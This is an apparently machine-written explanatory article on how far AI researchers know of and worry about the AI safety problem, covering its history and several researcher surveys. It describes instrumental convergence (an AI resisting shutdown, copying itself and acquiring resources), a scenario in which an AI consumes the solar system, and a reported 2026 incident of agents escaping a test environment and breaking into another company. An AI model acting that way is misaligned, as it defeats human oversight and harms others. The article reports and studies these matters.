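# How widely AI researchers and militaries know of the AI safety problem, and how far they take it seriously

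## The friendliness problem and the dispute over who knows of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In the early 2000s, few researchers openly worked towards it, and even fewer asked what it would do once running. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of those who asked. He coined the term "friendly AI" for a highly capable AI whose goals are and remain good for humanity. The friendliness problem is how to build one. It is part of AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems of every kind.

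People who think the problem is real have disagreed ever since about how many AI developers have heard of it, whether the people who care about it are leaving the field, and whether a military would use a safe design if someone found one. The answers affect practical choices, such as whether to start organising developers or explain the danger to them first.

### Why safety had to come first

*What is Friendly AI* (2001), a short introduction on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, defines Friendly AI as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky (2001) defined the term more precisely in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used it to describe outward behaviour, and did not assume that programmers would produce that behaviour by copying the human instinct for friendship. He applied the term to every AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals,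 however much more advanced it is.

Yudkowsky's case for designing safety in from the start rests on that last condition. An AI that can plan may also be able to improve itself and add computing hardware, and transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, so it could quickly pass the human level. A safeguard that depends on the AI being less clever than its operators, or on its believing something false, may work for a while but will then fail. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could contain such a system by force either. Safety therefore depends on the AI's goals, which the programmers have to get right while they can still correct them.

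The argument does not involve malice. In one scenario Yudkowsky discussed, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Everyone who hears the story sees at once that this is unfriendly. People use a great deal of unstated knowledge to make that judgement, and he hoped for an AI that would fully understand it.

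Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even if its programmers had not asked for it, because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal. This thesis is now usually called instrumental convergence.

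In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he realised in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed to build in 1997 could have killed everyone. He concluded that he should not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe to do so. According to him, other AGI researchers tended to answer that a project which stopped to work on safety would lose to projects that did not.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a version of that objection in the comments. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so cautious developers were unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner if nobody knew it was safe. Legg had clearly heard of the problem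 and thought about it, but he disagreed with trying to solve it before having a concrete AGI design.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

The word "friendly" did not help the idea's reception. One MIRI research fellow said in a LessWrong discussion that "Friendliness just sounds silly". MIRI dropped the word in 2014. A participant in the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalled that drafts of MIRI's research agenda switched to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November.

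A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traced the word "alignment" to "the value alignment problem", a phrase the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used in a November 2014 essay. On this account, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016. It came into wide use in 2018 with a newsletter and a discussion site, the Alignment Forum, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020. It is uncertain who coined the term. Some people at MIRI remember Russell suggesting it, but he told a participant in the thread on the term's origin that he had not coined it. The same participant dated the idea at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s.

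The change of term also changed the meaning. Alignment, as most people now use the word, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and it leaves open whose goals these are. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI still called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, but by 2016 the institute was writing about the interests of a system's operators. An AI that faithfully serves a general is aligned in the later sense but may be far from friendly. The change also makes it harder to count who knows of the problem. A researcher who didn't recognize the term "friendly AI" in 2012 might have known the worry under another name, and some of the later growth in awareness may be the spread of a shared vocabulary.

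### Three disputes on LessWrong

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site for essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky helped start in 2009. In 2012 an AGI start-up called Vicarious raised $15 million. The opening post of the thread *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* supposed that this would prompt $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money went to basic capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work.

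Another participant thought that was small, estimating that there were probably 10,000 researchers in AI-related fields, and so at least 10,000 person-years of effort every year. Someone replied that most of those people were not working on anything like AGI. The participants disagreed about whom to count, and had not yet asked what those people knew.

That question came up after one commenter proposed persuading programmers to refuse work on unsafe AGI projects, since they were in such demand that they could easily find other jobs. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, doubted the plan. He answered that persuasion might work if very few people were making the real progress, but that programmers are hard to organize and he did not expect success if the plan needed more than about 100,000 of them. The commenter asked whether he had evidence of how many programmers already understood the existential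 risk from AGI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The nearest thing to research on this was a series of interviews with AI experts between 2011 and 2013. The commenter knew of no such research and doubted that any existed, so the commenter made an estimate.

### Ten million visits

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted between 1.2 and 1.45 million American programmers in 2010, depending on whether web developers were included. LessWrong had over 13,000 registered users and had received over 10 million visits, a little more than half of them from Americans. That made about eight visits for every American programmer, on the lower count. Many of the site's readers were programmers. The commenter therefore thought it possible that a majority of American programmers had at least heard of existential risk or the Singularity Institute, and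 that perhaps 50% "already know about it and get it".

The trouble is that a visit is an event and not a person. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers, neither of which the commenter had:

programmers reached = American visits × share of those visits made by programmers ÷ average visits per programmer

Half of American programmers is 600,000 to 725,000 people. If the site had 5 million American visits and programmers made all of them, which is a generous assumption, it could have reached that many programmers only if each visited no more than seven or eight times on average. If programmers made half the visits, the limit falls to about four. Regular readers of discussion sites return more often than that. Someone who visited once a week for three years made about 150 visits, and fewer than 17,000 such readers would account for 2.5 million.

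Occasional visitors add to the total, but a person who arrives from a search engine and leaves after one page may never have seen anything about AI, since much of LessWrong was about reasoning and habits of mind. The same commenter reported elsewhere on the site that a popular article had about 200,000 views and a "bounce rate" of about 90%, meaning that roughly nine in ten visitors left without opening another page.

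The figures set only very loose limits. There cannot have been many more visitors than visits, but 5 million visits is several times the number of American programmers, so that limit excludes nothing. The number of registered accounts is firmer. If every account had belonged to an American programmer, the account holders would have made up about 1% of the profession. The data fit a true share of 1% about as well as a share of 50%. The commenter had suggested half as a possibility and called for proper research. That share remains possible, though the visits don't support it.

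Another problem was that the estimate covered all 1.2 million programmers, most of whom never work on AI. Even a sound figure for that group would have shown little about the people who mattered, the 10,000 or so researchers in AI-related fields. They might have known far more about the problem than other programmers, or they might have dismissed it more readily because they had heard weak versions of it.

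### Who stays, and who would use it

The plan to refuse work led to the second dispute. If the programmers who see a danger turn down the job, it goes to those who don't. This is adverse selection, because the most careful people leave and the group becomes less careful. The commenter saw the same effect in a proposal to patent every conceivable AGI design and license each one only after someone had shown it to be safe, because law-abiding developers would hold back while people who ignored the law carried on. But the commenter also assumed that good programmers were scarce, so refusals might slow a project down as well as make it less careful. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the project can replace the people it loses.

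The third dispute concerned states. The philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject at West Point, the US Army's academy, had suggested that humanity might be able to set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI, and still choose to slow or restrict the work. Shulman (2011), writing from the Singularity Institute, saw a pressure against such restraint, because a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage and so cause an arms race. The LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* went further and argued that the militaries of powerful countries, unless they were very naive, would not leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Both arguments make it likely that militaries would want AGI, but neither shows whether they would want a friendly one or recognise the difference.

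### Ignored, or known and postponed

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, wrote that Yudkowsky's approach to friendly AI had serious conceptual and theoretical problems and that most AGI researchers did not accept it. He added that the AGI community had ignored it "because people have not bothered to criticize it". Wang knew the people he was writing about, so his remark is good evidence of their attitude, but it is still one man's impression. It also concerns only Yudkowsky's approach, which a researcher could reject while worrying about AI in some other way.

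LessWrong readers drew different lessons from it. One blamed Yudkowsky for writing too little about AI that was concrete enough to criticise; a hostile commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* had already called his method "vague to the point of uselessness". Another replied that he would mind AGI researchers ignoring Yudkowsky less if they studied the risks themselves, but they did not seem to. The two sides also disagreed on substance. A participant noted that Wang and most of his colleagues did not believe an AGI could improve itself fast enough to escape control, a view that left little cause for alarm. But someone else pointed out that physicists had looked hard at whether their experiments might cause a catastrophe before they dismissed the idea, and nobody in the discussion could name a comparable effort in AI.

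The MIRI research fellow who disliked the word "friendliness" held almost the opposite view. He said that people well outside MIRI knew roughly what the risk was, including Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google. According to him, they thought it was too early to act, but would attend to the problem if they saw AGI getting close or were building it themselves. The standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Norvig wrote with Russell, gives some support to the claim that the risk was known, since its third edition of 2009 contains a short passage on friendly AI. The rest of his account is weaker, because it reports second-hand what Gates and Norvig thought and predicts what they would do later.

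Wang and the research fellow may both have been right. A few prominent people can know of a risk and put off dealing with it while most of their colleagues never think about it.

### Awareness, concern, priority and action

Much of this argument made no progress because people used "knowing about the problem" to mean several different things. Awareness means having heard of the problem or its main concepts, whether or not one agrees with them. Concern means believing the problem is real and important. Priority means ranking it above other worries, and action means doing something different because of it. The commenter's phrase "know about it and get it" combines awareness and concern. If the research fellow described them correctly, Gates and Norvig were aware of the problem and somewhat concerned, but had put off prioritizing it or acting on it.

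One of these does not always lead to the next. Yudkowsky compared his younger self to teenagers who do not wear seat belts. They would admit that a crash can kill them, but the thought is not quite real to them. A seventeen-year-old driver might have heard about road deaths and sincerely believe that seat belts prevent them, but leave his off because he cares more about looking relaxed in front of his friends. The next day he buckles up to avoid a lecture from his father, who is in the passenger seat. His beliefs and priorities have not changed, but anyone who saw him only on the second day would think he was a careful driver.

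## How many AI researchers have heard of the problem

The simplest way to measure awareness is to ask researchers whether they have heard of the problem. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, came close to this in 2011, when he began emailing AI experts a short list of questions about machine intelligence. He told them he wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI".

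### Kruel's interviews

Kruel interviewed 37 people, according to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series from 2011 to 2013, while AI Impacts thinks it probably ended in 2012. Without a fixed list, Kruel wrote to people with good academic reputations, people he found through Wikipedia and keyword searches, and people his readers suggested. Some never answered, including Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI and the first person Kruel wrote to. The 37 are therefore not a representative sample of AI researchers.

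An early version of Kruel's questions asked how current awareness compared with the ideal level. Nils Nilsson, another founder of the field, thought it was not as high as it should be. Peter Bentley of University College London replied that the whole idea was "blown up out of all proportion" and that researchers were well aware of the potential risks. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, answered "Low", but then explained why concern, rather than awareness, was low. All three were giving their impressions of other people. Kruel later dropped the question.

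His only question about the experts' own knowledge concerned mathematical theories of ideal AI, such as AIXI, a formal model of a perfect decision-maker. A researcher could know those theories well without having come across an argument that AI might be dangerous. William Uther, who knew all of them, said he had concluded from them that AI is hard.

Some LessWrong readers objected that Kruel's experts were judging arguments they had never encountered. One thought that only Nilsson, among an early batch of four experts, seemed to know Omohundro's argument that an AI would resist being switched off. That reader expected little useful information from the other three on extinction or friendliness. Another wrote that most of the experts had never come across Yudkowsky's ideas.

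Kruel answered that many of the experts knew of the idea of making AI non-dangerous, and some had heard of the Singularity Institute. One was surprised that no question mentioned paperclips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. Kruel also doubted that reading Omohundro's paper would change anyone's mind, since he had found it unconvincing himself.

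The answers partly support both sides. Uther wrote that an off switch isn't hard to build in and would usually deal with a machine that ran amok. He may never have come across Omohundro's argument, or he may have known it and thought it wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers to Kruel's questions. Other interviewees clearly knew the debate. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, criticised the Singularity Institute by name, and the computer scientist Eray Özkural referred to "Omohundro drives" without being prompted. AI Impacts noted that most of the 37 found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction. It is uncertain how many of them were rejecting the argument and how many were thinking only of a film plot.

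### What 97 researchers had heard of in 2022

In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers and asked them directly whether they had heard of the AI safety problem. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's largest conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only in academia, and the largest group was the 38 PhD students.

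Gates asked interviewees whether they had heard of the term "AI safety" and what it meant to them, and then whether they had heard of "AI alignment". Of these interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates interviewed fewer than a hundred people, so chance alone could move the 41% figure by about ten percentage points either way.

The two figures differ mostly because the term "AI safety" covers more than alignment. When Gates and a colleague sorted the interviewees by research area, they counted work on robustness, privacy and fairness as near-term AI safety. An engineer who stops self-driving cars from misreading road signs may have heard of AI safety without ever thinking about an AI with goals of its own. The figure for alignment is therefore the better measure of how many knew of the friendliness problem by name.

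Some people knew the idea of AI alignment, or grasped it at once, without knowing the term. Gates described an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, not to exploit people and to avoid side effects, and explained that nobody yet knows how to express such wishes in mathematics that a machine can follow. Gates then asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. At some point in the conversation 55 people accepted the argument, and 30 of them had not heard of AI alignment. A survey that asked only about the term would have counted those 30 as unaware of the problem.

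Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, were more likely than others to know the terms "AI safety" and "alignment". Researchers in computer vision were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. Senior researchers and those working in the UK were more likely to know of alignment. Gates made a great many of these comparisons, and the groups were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

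### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field went further in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and tested knowledge of particular concepts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He also emailed around 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. Respondents needed a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one accepted paper. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

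Field reports that the sample was 66.3% academics, 16.3% people in industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. The 66.3% does not match any whole number of people out of 111, but all four figures fit a total of 86, which is close to the 87 who reached the last part of the survey. A total of 86 would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and only eight safety researchers, so the results for academics are much more reliable than those for the other groups.

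Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The safety concepts were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (methods for checking and controlling AI systems more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The middle column below is 100% minus the two shares that Field reports.

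| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

At least 37% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Of all the experts, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and about 16% more knew a little about it. The true share who had heard of it is higher than 37%, because some of the remaining 63% had heard the term but knew nothing more. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. The survey does show that few experts could have explained instrumental convergence with confidence.

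Field compared familiarity with safety concepts and machine-learning concepts, matching the two lists by how specialised the terms were. Among the most basic terms, 33% of respondents had at best heard of the alignment problem, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and none for machine-learning algorithms. The gap was smaller for more specialised terms. Some 63% had at best heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 43% for empirical risk minimisation, the theory behind training a model to make few errors on its data. Experts often don't know the vocabulary of a neighbouring specialty, which explains some of the unfamiliarity Field found.

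People can also hold the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. When Field asked whether drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, 51% agreed, well over twice the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

Awareness of alignment seems to have grown. Gates found that 41% had heard of it in 2022, while at least 67% of Field's respondents knew a little or more about it. The safety researchers in Field's sample do not explain the difference, because the figure for academics alone was 70%. ChatGPT came out between the two studies and brought AI risk into the news. But only one in ten of the people Field wrote to took part, and he acknowledges experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. The rise is probably real but may be much smaller than 26 points.

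### Whether ignorance explains the lack of concern

Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

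If he is right, explaining the problem to more researchers should make more of them worry. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. In the comparison on turning off an AI, the 15% of those who knew scalable oversight is only three or four people. The safety researchers also strengthen the correlation, because they know the concepts from their work and were far more worried than anyone else. With about eight of them in a sample of this size, they could account for much of the link.

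The influence could also run the other way, with views about when AGI will come affecting both what people read and how much they worry. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries off has little reason to read about how to control it, and 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. David Plaisted, one of the experts Kruel interviewed, had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that others weren't more concerned. He still didn't worry, because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. In Gates's interviews, people who thought AGI would never arrive were less likely to accept the argument about alignment after hearing it.

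An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. He assigned each respondent at random to one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment;
- Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies;
- a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future;
- a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, as a baseline.

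Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the texts had made a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main cause. The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because the 87 respondents were spread over four texts, with about 22 readers for each. They also read only a few pages, in less than five minutes, which is not enough to learn a literature.

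Gates's conversations exposed people to the arguments for longer. Five to six months later, 82 of the 86 people Gates wrote to answered a follow-up, and 42 of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The effect was more common among those who had not accepted the alignment argument (about 60%) than among those who had (45%). But Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed, and people may simply have found the subject interesting. Only 12 said they had done anything new in their work as a result, and none of those 12 were among the 13 who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research.

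About 60% of the interviewees who had already heard of alignment accepted the argument, as did a little over half of those who hadn't. This small gap is the best evidence that ignorance is not the main obstacle. Many people gave reasons for rejecting the argument after hearing it. Some thought that ordinary development would solve alignment problems as they came up, or that testing would catch them. Others pointed out that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either. On Omohundro's point, interviewees most often replied that designers would not choose goals that led an AI to protect itself and that people would supervise it.

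Some of these replies may be mistaken, but the people who gave them had heard and understood the argument. Researchers also don't need to know the vocabulary to be concerned, since 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Teaching the concepts would probably make some researchers more worried, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to settle the disagreement.

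### Counting projects instead of people

A different approach is to check which projects trying to build AGI deal with safety. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, published what he called the first survey of this kind, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He found 45 active AGI projects and treated that number as a minimum, because he had probably missed some.

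The institute repeated the survey three years later. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) recorded seven attributes of each project, including whether it engaged with safety. QuantumRobin's *If the artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a dream*, a forum post about the report, gives the new total as 72. This is 60% higher than the earlier total, partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that the earlier survey had missed.

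Both surveys relied on what projects had published, so "no engagement found" can describe a team that has never heard of the problem, one that discusses it every week in private, or one that has considered it and decided it isn't worth writing about publicly. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that most corporate projects did not state that they aimed to make a profit, though many of them presumably did. Silence about safety likewise doesn't show that a project is unaware of the problem.

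Public statements can also overstate awareness, since a company can publish a page on safety that most of its engineers have never read. And because the surveys count projects, not people, a professor with two students counts as much as a laboratory with hundreds of staff. The surveys show who is trying to build AGI and what they are willing to say publicly, but the share of projects with a safety statement cannot be converted into a share of researchers who know of the problem.

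### Who counts as an AGI researcher

The studies also disagree because they cover different people. Gates and Field mostly reached authors of machine-learning papers, many of whom work on narrow problems and have no plans to build AGI. Kruel's group was more mixed. Among 27 of his interviewees who had made usable forecasts, AI Impacts counted 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers and four people from outside the field.

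Self-described AGI researchers are a small community with its own conferences, and their answers to Kruel suggest that they were probably more aware of the friendliness problem than most machine-learning authors. Pei Wang asked whether the Wright brothers should have had to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, called defining friendliness to the human race "a pipe dream". Loosemore thought that making AI friendly was absolutely essential and not very difficult. These men disagreed with Yudkowsky and with one another, but they had all thought about the problem. A survey of people like them might have found very high awareness and a good deal of scepticism.

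Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, are a third group and arguably the most important. Neither Gates nor Field sampled them separately. Field had only about 14 respondents from industry, too few to represent this group, and he does not say that any worked at a frontier laboratory. The available evidence comes from individuals. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that a person could be comfortable with such ideas. If he did this with the people DeepMind was hiring, its early staff had heard of the problem from their own employer.

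A survey of the whole field would reveal little about what such a group knows. Suppose that 500 people work on the most capable models and that there are 10,000 other AI researchers, 41% of whom have heard of alignment. If all 500 have heard of it, the overall figure is 44%. If none of them have, it is 39%. The difference is smaller than the margin of error in Gates's interviews, so a survey with that margin could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

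## How many AI researchers say they are worried

Published figures for how many AI researchers worry about a catastrophe run from 3% to 78%. A survey led by University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents to both surveys were mostly academics, but the questions were very different. A researcher could agree with Field's statement and still name another worry in the UCL survey.

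### What researchers name first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) carried out the UCL survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, 77% from people in universities or research organisations and the rest from industry or the public sector. Some respondents were not AI specialists in the narrow sense, since the list included scientists who apply AI in their own fields and social scientists who study it.

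The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 of the 4,260 respondents answered it. They sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding the results unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

Malicious use of AI came first with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. More researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%) or AI systems' mistakes (4.0%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people deploy it.

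The published shares add up to about 137%, because many answers went into more than one category. Someone who wrote about deepfakes and then about rogue AI would count towards both misinformation and existential risk. The 3.4% is therefore the share of people who mentioned existential risk at all, and the share who put it first may be smaller.

But the team also divided closely related worries among several other categories: alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under "safety" read "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which is close to a statement of the friendliness problem. Adding these four categories to the 3% gives 12% of respondents, or fewer if any answers fell into more than one category. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, accepts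 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment, but still considers such fears a small part of the whole.

The categories also record how a harm comes about, not how large it is, so malicious use includes both a researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague and one who fears fake invoices. This matters because some of the people closest to the technology fear such a plague. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its reporters privately asked almost every AI leader they met a similar question, and nearly all named a killer pathogen. Karanam found that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind, so nobody can tell how many of the 10.6% were thinking of a catastrophe.

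Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### How likely researchers think the worst outcome is

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, asking them to estimate the probability of the worst outcome. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical, so the results can be compared over time, although the respondents changed.

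In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This was one of four slightly different wordings, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

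The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question about extinction or disempowerment. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

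Opinion moved less than the median suggests. The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. In December 2024, just over half of the respondents answered 10% or more. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

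The mean of 18% is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. If those who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 12%, the remaining 26% of researchers would have to average a little over 50% to produce that mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a similar mean, 50.5%, among people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard University, surveyed before it began. The researchers therefore include a large group who think the danger is small and a smaller group who think it may be as likely as not.

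People who quote the survey often simplify it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future. A respondent could have given 10% while thinking that most of that risk was of losing control rather than dying. Half the respondents gave 10% or less.

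Researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much more than their estimates of its risk. AI Impacts asks for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth round. The respondents were not consistent, since they also gave 2098 as the year by which there is an even chance that every occupation can be automated. Still, someone who expects such machines in 18 years has more reason to worry than someone who expected them in 45, so it is surprising that the estimated risk has risen only modestly.

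AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% of researchers in the fourth round thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer, 46%, were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, which is the friendliness problem.

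### Support for more safety work

In the same round, 72% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority. This is one of the firmest results in the series, but the question was broad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the subject as research aimed at minimising potential risks from AI systems, so a researcher worried about racist hiring programs could agree as readily as one who fears human extinction.

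Researchers can want more safety research without wanting AI to develop more slowly. When AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The share who preferred a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% between the third and fourth rounds of the survey.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Most engineers would want an acceptable balance, so the 77% probably includes many people with no particular fear of AGI. The survey also found that 76% thought scaling up current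 methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which would give them less reason to treat its dangers as urgent.

Field's 78% has a similar weakness. Respondents agreed that technical researchers *should* be concerned about catastrophic risks, which people can believe without being worried themselves. "Catastrophic risks" can also include a cyberattack on a power grid, not only an AI with goals of its own. The figure shows that few researchers think the subject unworthy of attention, but not that 78% of them are worried.

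### Before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Other developers disclosed similar incidents soon after. All the surveys described so far took place before then, including the fourth AI Impacts survey, whose answers were about 21 months old when it came out.

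Two expert studies from shortly before the incidents show that the level of concern depends heavily on the outcome in question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, collected in late 2025 according to MIT Sloan. Each expert chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice received only about twice that share. The five-year limit also discouraged experts from choosing dangers they expected later.

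NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that these experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if no further safeguards were added. They counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A severe enough series of cyberattacks might therefore qualify through financial losses alone.

In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, set a much higher threshold when it asked its expert panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For 2030 the figures are 0.08% and 1%. A newspaper could truthfully report this forecast, the five-year estimate or the AI Impacts median as "experts see a 10% risk", although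 the three refer to very different events.

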